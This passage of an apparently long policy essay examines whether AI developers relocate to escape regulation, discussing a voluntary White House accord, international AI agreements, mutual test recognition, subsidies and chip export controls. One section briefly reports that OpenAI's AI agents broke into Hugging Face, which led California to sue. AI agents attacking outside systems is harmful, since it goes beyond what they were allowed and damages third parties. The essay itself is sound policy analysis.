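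If a government refuses rules that its leading AI developers want, fear that those developers will leave is probably not the reason. It might be worried about smaller companies, or about the stock market, which fell slightly after executives called for a slowdown. In Trump's case, dislike of regulation and rivalry with China are simpler explanations.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

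A believer in the golden straitjacket could say the theory predicts this. A government afraid of driving companies away would ask for promises instead of passing a law, because a company that dislikes a promise can break it without moving. The companies also had a say in what they promised. On this view, the accord looks like regulation but puts no new limits on them.

But the theory also predicts that the government would ask for very little, and it asked the companies to hire outside auditors by a deadline, which is more than American federal law had ever required of them. None of the six is known to have threatened to leave. Anthropic had already asked for stronger measures, so the government could have made these mandatory with little risk of driving the company away. The government seems to have chosen voluntary commitments more because Trump opposes regulation than because it feared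 companies would leave.

The accord is therefore weak evidence either way. It would count more clearly against the straitjacket theory if the government punished a company for missing a deadline or turned the January standards into law. It would support the theory if a company missed the deadline and the government dropped the requirement for fear of losing the company's investment.

### California takes OpenAI to court

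On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A year earlier the state's attorney general had counted OpenAI's promise to stay in California among his achievements.

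California's lawsuit against OpenAI is good evidence that the state's dependence on the industry does not stop it from confronting one of its best-known companies, at least after a serious incident. California sued when investors were nervous about AI companies and other states were competing for their offices and data centres. If it had mainly been afraid of losing OpenAI, it would have had good reason to settle quietly.

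It is weaker evidence of whether California would adopt a costly new rule. OpenAI cannot escape responsibility for the July attack by moving to Texas now, so threatening to leave would give little protection in court. It could still threaten to take future jobs elsewhere, but would have to do so at its own expense. The court orders Anthropic proposed would be a harder test, because a company could avoid some of them by moving its researchers.

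## Can governments reduce the pressure, and should they?

In the relocation formula, a developer weighs the cost it would avoid by moving (c) against the value of its present location (A) and the cost of moving (M). A government that wants strict rules without losing developers can try to lower c by writing rules that apply wherever the developer goes or by persuading other countries to adopt them too. It can also try to raise A by making its own territory more attractive, or raise M by restricting what a company may take abroad.

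### Rules that follow the customer

A sales-based rule brings c close to zero, but it works badly for models a company uses only internally. A government can narrow that gap by placing the duty on the seller, as California's SB 53 partly does, so that any company with customers in the country must also test its internal models, wherever they run. But a California regulator would find it hard to check what a company does in a laboratory in Dublin.

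A company can also withdraw its product or publish its model. A country that provides 1% of a developer's revenue has little power to prevent a withdrawal. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, discusses publication in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He writes that a lab that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". Once a model's weights are online, people can download them without buying anything from the developer, and the regulator may have nobody to fine except the businesses that use them. Publishing a model would be expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic, though, because they would be giving away what they sell.

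### A common minimum

A frontier developer could not avoid a rule by moving if every country that could host it had the same rule, even if each country applied the rule only to activity inside its borders. Common standards would therefore help most with limits on training. Only a few countries would need to agree at first. The United States has most of the computing capacity and designs most of the chips, Taiwan makes them, and the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

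The difficulty with an international agreement is that a country can gain by staying out of it. If nineteen of the twenty countries that could host a developer agree to limit training, the twentieth can expect to attract any developer that leaves, along with its taxes and jobs, and it still benefits from the other countries' caution. The gain from staying out grows as more countries join.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to remove that profit. An International AI Organization would certify countries, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well a country oversees its airlines. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

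Suppose a developer has $68 billion in yearly revenue, makes 80% of its sales in the organisation's member countries, and could save $2 billion a year by moving to the twentieth country. Moving would put $54 billion of yearly revenue at risk, so the developer stays. The twentieth country gains nothing from its lax rules, and its own exporters may lose customers.

Countries are often tempted to leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept importing from uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. Members would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas usually they have to coordinate to enforce them.

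Joining could bring other benefits. A country with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, and might get better access to safe AI technology. Countries with leading developers would use their own regulators, which would help protect trade secrets. Companies already under strict rules would have a reason to lobby for the system, because they want their competitors to face the same costs. Trager and colleagues note that this motive is thought to be one reason American industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

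The import ban looks like the weakest part. Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a refrigerator whether an uncertified AI model helped design it. David Vogel saw the same problem with rules about how goods are made. A ban on the AI services themselves or a limit on chip exports would be easier to enforce. The other countries also could not put much pressure on the United States. Anthropic earned about two thirds of its 2025 revenue there, so a group without the United States could threaten only the remaining third.

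### Would the leading country join?

For the United States, joining also means giving up some chance of beating China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats this decision as a game. If losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero, a simplified version is that the leader joins when

value of the agreement > chance of winning × value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe).

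Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leading country, winning the race is worth 1.5, and the country has an 80% chance of winning. If an unrestrained race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the leader should join the agreement. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 10%, racing is worth 1.08, and it should stay out unless the country behind offers concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1.08.

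A small disagreement about the danger can therefore decide whether the leader favors an agreement. The size of the lead can too, because a longer lead raises the leader's chance of winning and makes an agreement on equal terms less attractive. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes the lead over China to be about seven months.

Countries would also want to know whether the others were complying. Koonin thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails here, because inspectors can look for enrichment plants and measure uranium, but a rented cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks just like one forecasting the weather. This argument is good for models of modest size but less convincing for frontier training, which needs data centres too large to hide easily. Finding out what the chips inside are doing is harder than finding the data centres.

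*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines how controls built into chips could help, including under a treaty with its own inspectors. It cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A more drastic draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence and check each other's compliance. Only a few countries would sit on its governing council, so that it could respond quickly.

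### What had governments agreed by December 2026?

No international agreement yet requires developers to test frontier models before release. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI regulation in May, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described a meeting planned for September as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. At a summit in Washington in late September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could help in an emergency,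 but it gives developers no new duties.

Reports differ on their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to minimum safeguards, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stresses their disagreement. The clearest result concerned military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, both sides agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

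Larger groups have mostly worked on other things. In July, founding members of a global AI organisation proposed by China signed its agreement (China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026)). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement in November, and that the organisation will concentrate on partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South.

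The United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026)). The group could one day set common safety standards, though it was not formed to do so. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had already described the split between the two countries.

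### Accepting one another's tests

Governments could make a smaller promise, to accept safety tests that a developer has already passed in another country. If five countries each require tests that cost $20 million, a developer that sells in all five pays $100 million, but only $20 million if they recognise one another's results. The saving hardly matters to Anthropic. For a company with $500 million in revenue, it reduces the cost from 20% of revenue to 4%, which could decide whether the company sells in a smaller country. Recognition therefore does more to stop developers from withdrawing products than to stop them from relocating.

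Drug regulation offers a precedent for governments accepting each other's safety checks. The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories, after years of assessing each other's inspectors. In AI, nine countries and the EU formed a network of safety institutes in 2024 and have tried joint testing, but they have made no general commitment to accept one another's results.

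Many governments are not ready to go further. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with contributors from several continents. Most countries were better prepared institutionally than they were for technical evaluation and verification, and fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report calls for model evaluations that countries can compare and review.

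If every country had to accept tests from any other, developers could choose the easiest examiner, and one weak testing agency could undermine all the others. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gave it a single privacy regulator for cross-border matters, and an Italian court later annulled Italy's fine against the company on that ground. Before accepting each other's tests, governments would need to agree on a minimum standard, and some would still refuse to share results about weapons or cyberattacks.

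### Money and electricity with conditions

A government can also make it more profitable for developers to stay. Cheap electricity or a quick grid connection raises A, and the government can limit either offer to companies that accept safety duties. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so a discount of $25 per megawatt-hour would be worth $219 million a year, slightly more than the high guess for compliance costs given earlier. Taxpayers or other electricity customers would have to cover the discount.

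President Biden tried something similar in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, with conditions that included evaluating the national security risks of models developed there. Trump revoked the order that July, so nobody learned whether developers would have accepted the terms.

If a government offers AI developers low electricity prices in return for safety duties, a rival can match the price without the duties, and developers might take that offer instead. Few governments can win a bidding war. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) cites a Saudi plan to invest $40 billion in AI developers and notes that most countries cannot spend that much. Aaronson also warns that programmes which exclude foreign companies may break trade rules. A safety condition that applied equally to domestic and foreign companies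 should be easier to defend.

Subsidies can also weaken enforcement. A minister who has spent billions on a data centre will not want to suspend the company that uses it. The conditions attached to a subsidy would need to be specific enough for a regulator or court to apply them even when the minister would prefer that they didn't.

### Making it harder to leave

Limits on exporting chips or models raise M. The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, mainly to stop restricted users from renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). But the rule also affects where an American developer can put its headquarters.

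As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying companies that are based in the United States or whose parent company is. A qualifying American developer can therefore still build in Malaysia, but it would probably lose the exception if it moved its headquarters to Singapore. The rule also formally cancelled an unenforced control on exporting model weights, so models remain easy to move.

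Trump's threatened tax on foreign data centres would go further by penalising construction abroad. Both measures could backfire. A founder who expects to be trapped in a country later can start the company somewhere else, while M is still tiny. Foreign customers may also look for other suppliers. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it wanted to develop its own, AsiaOne reports. Aaronson argues that export controls and similar policies can reduce the trust between countries that common standards would need.

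### Why keep the pressure?

Preventing companies from leaving also removes a protection against bad government. Montesquieu welcomed mobile wealth because it made rulers more careful. If a company can leave, officials have to consider whether a rule's benefits justify its burdens. The Commerce Department's sudden order in June 2026 gave AI developers reason to share Montesquieu's view.

Governments can also learn from a departure that a rule is badly designed. Every company complains about rules because complaining is easy, but moving a research team costs money. If a team moved to a country with equally thorough tests and half the paperwork, officials at home would have good evidence that some of their forms were useless. A threat to move is much weaker evidence, since it may be a bluff. Even a real departure is ambiguous, because a company might leave to avoid a well-designed rule that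 is expensive to follow.

Different rules also let governments learn from one another. New York, for example, will require most incident reports sooner than California does. In a few years, officials may be able to compare the two states and see whether the faster reports helped anyone or were mostly guesswork, which they couldn't do if both states followed one national rule.

A mistake in a shared international rule can also last a long time. Most current laws identify dangerous models by how much computing power was used to train them. If smaller models become equally dangerous, a treaty based on that measure would miss them in every member country until the members agreed to change it. The Basel accords had a similar weakness, because their low capital requirement for mortgages encouraged banks in many countries to take on the same risk. This is a strong argument against detailed global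 rules, but a weaker one against a short list of minimum duties.

### Koonin's doubts about restraint

Koonin raises the more basic doubt that countries would keep to limits on AI development even if they signed them. He compares such limits to climate agreements, where the costs are immediate and the benefits are spread across the world. Governments would have a further reason to cheat because AI brings military power. He expects democracies to comply visibly while authoritarian states treat compliance as optional. Limits on AI, unlike a ban on weapons, would also mean giving up better medicine and faster economic growth, so doctors, farmers and many others would oppose them.

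Koonin would keep some domestic oversight. Developers would document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and show the records in confidence to a government body, which could require them to fix problems but would not have to approve each release beforehand. He would also spend public money on protecting critical infrastructure and on research into how AI models work internally. These measures put little burden on developers and so would give them almost no reason to leave.

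His case is persuasive against a broad limit on AI progress. It is weaker against common testing and reporting duties, because he also says nations comply when compliance is cheap, and those duties would cost a large developer well under 1% of its revenue. He contrasts AI labs with banks, which cannot easily escape supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and the central bank. But frontier developers also depend on things governments can withhold, such as chips and access to customers.

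Koonin does support narrow international agreements, for example on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or on AI that designs biological weapons. His model is synthetic DNA screening, in which governments can ask a small number of suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences. Even narrow agreements are hard to reach. In November 2026, UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended with a plan to continue until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Niall Ferguson, writing separately for Hoover, is more hopeful and wants the United States and China to build a détente around AI arms control.

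### Who bears the harm?

The best reason to reduce the pressure is that a developer's host country may suffer only a small part of the damage the developer's models do. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could use AI to design a pathogen in one country and release it in another, or copy a stolen model anywhere. A country can regulate the models companies sell to its citizens, but this will not protect it from an attack by someone using a model abroad.

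In Oates and Schwab's efficient case, competition works because the same voters get the wages and breathe the pollution. Suppose instead that a safety rule would prevent $5 billion of expected harm worldwide, 10% of it in the host country, and would cost the host $1 billion in lost investment. The host's voters would save $500 million and lose $1 billion, so they reject the rule out of self-interest. Foreigners, who would bear the other 90% of the harm, have no vote. The world would have gained at least $4 billion from the rule, and more if some of the investment had only moved elsewhere.

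Even if no company could move, a government might still reject a rule that slowed its AI developers down, because most of the benefit would go to people abroad. If companies can move, the government also risks losing investment. Small countries have the weakest reason to be strict, since they usually suffer the smallest share of any worldwide damage and can gain a great deal from a single large developer. Making it harder for companies to leave therefore cannot fully replace agreement between governments.

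The argument for joint rules is much weaker when the harm stays within one country. If a data centre strains a town's water supply or a hiring system treats local applicants unfairly, the voters who benefit from the investment also live with many of the consequences, so governments can reasonably try different rules. Trager and colleagues likewise want shared minimum standards for threats to public safety, but would let each country decide other matters, such as how strictly to protect privacy.

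Even those minimum standards could contain mistakes. Governments could limit the damage by giving a common rule an expiry date, perhaps five years after it takes effect. The rule would then lapse unless they agreed to renew it, whereas most treaties stay in force until members agree to change them. But a single powerful member could end a good rule by refusing to renew it, so an expiry date makes more sense for technical details, such as the computing threshold, than for the basic duty to test.
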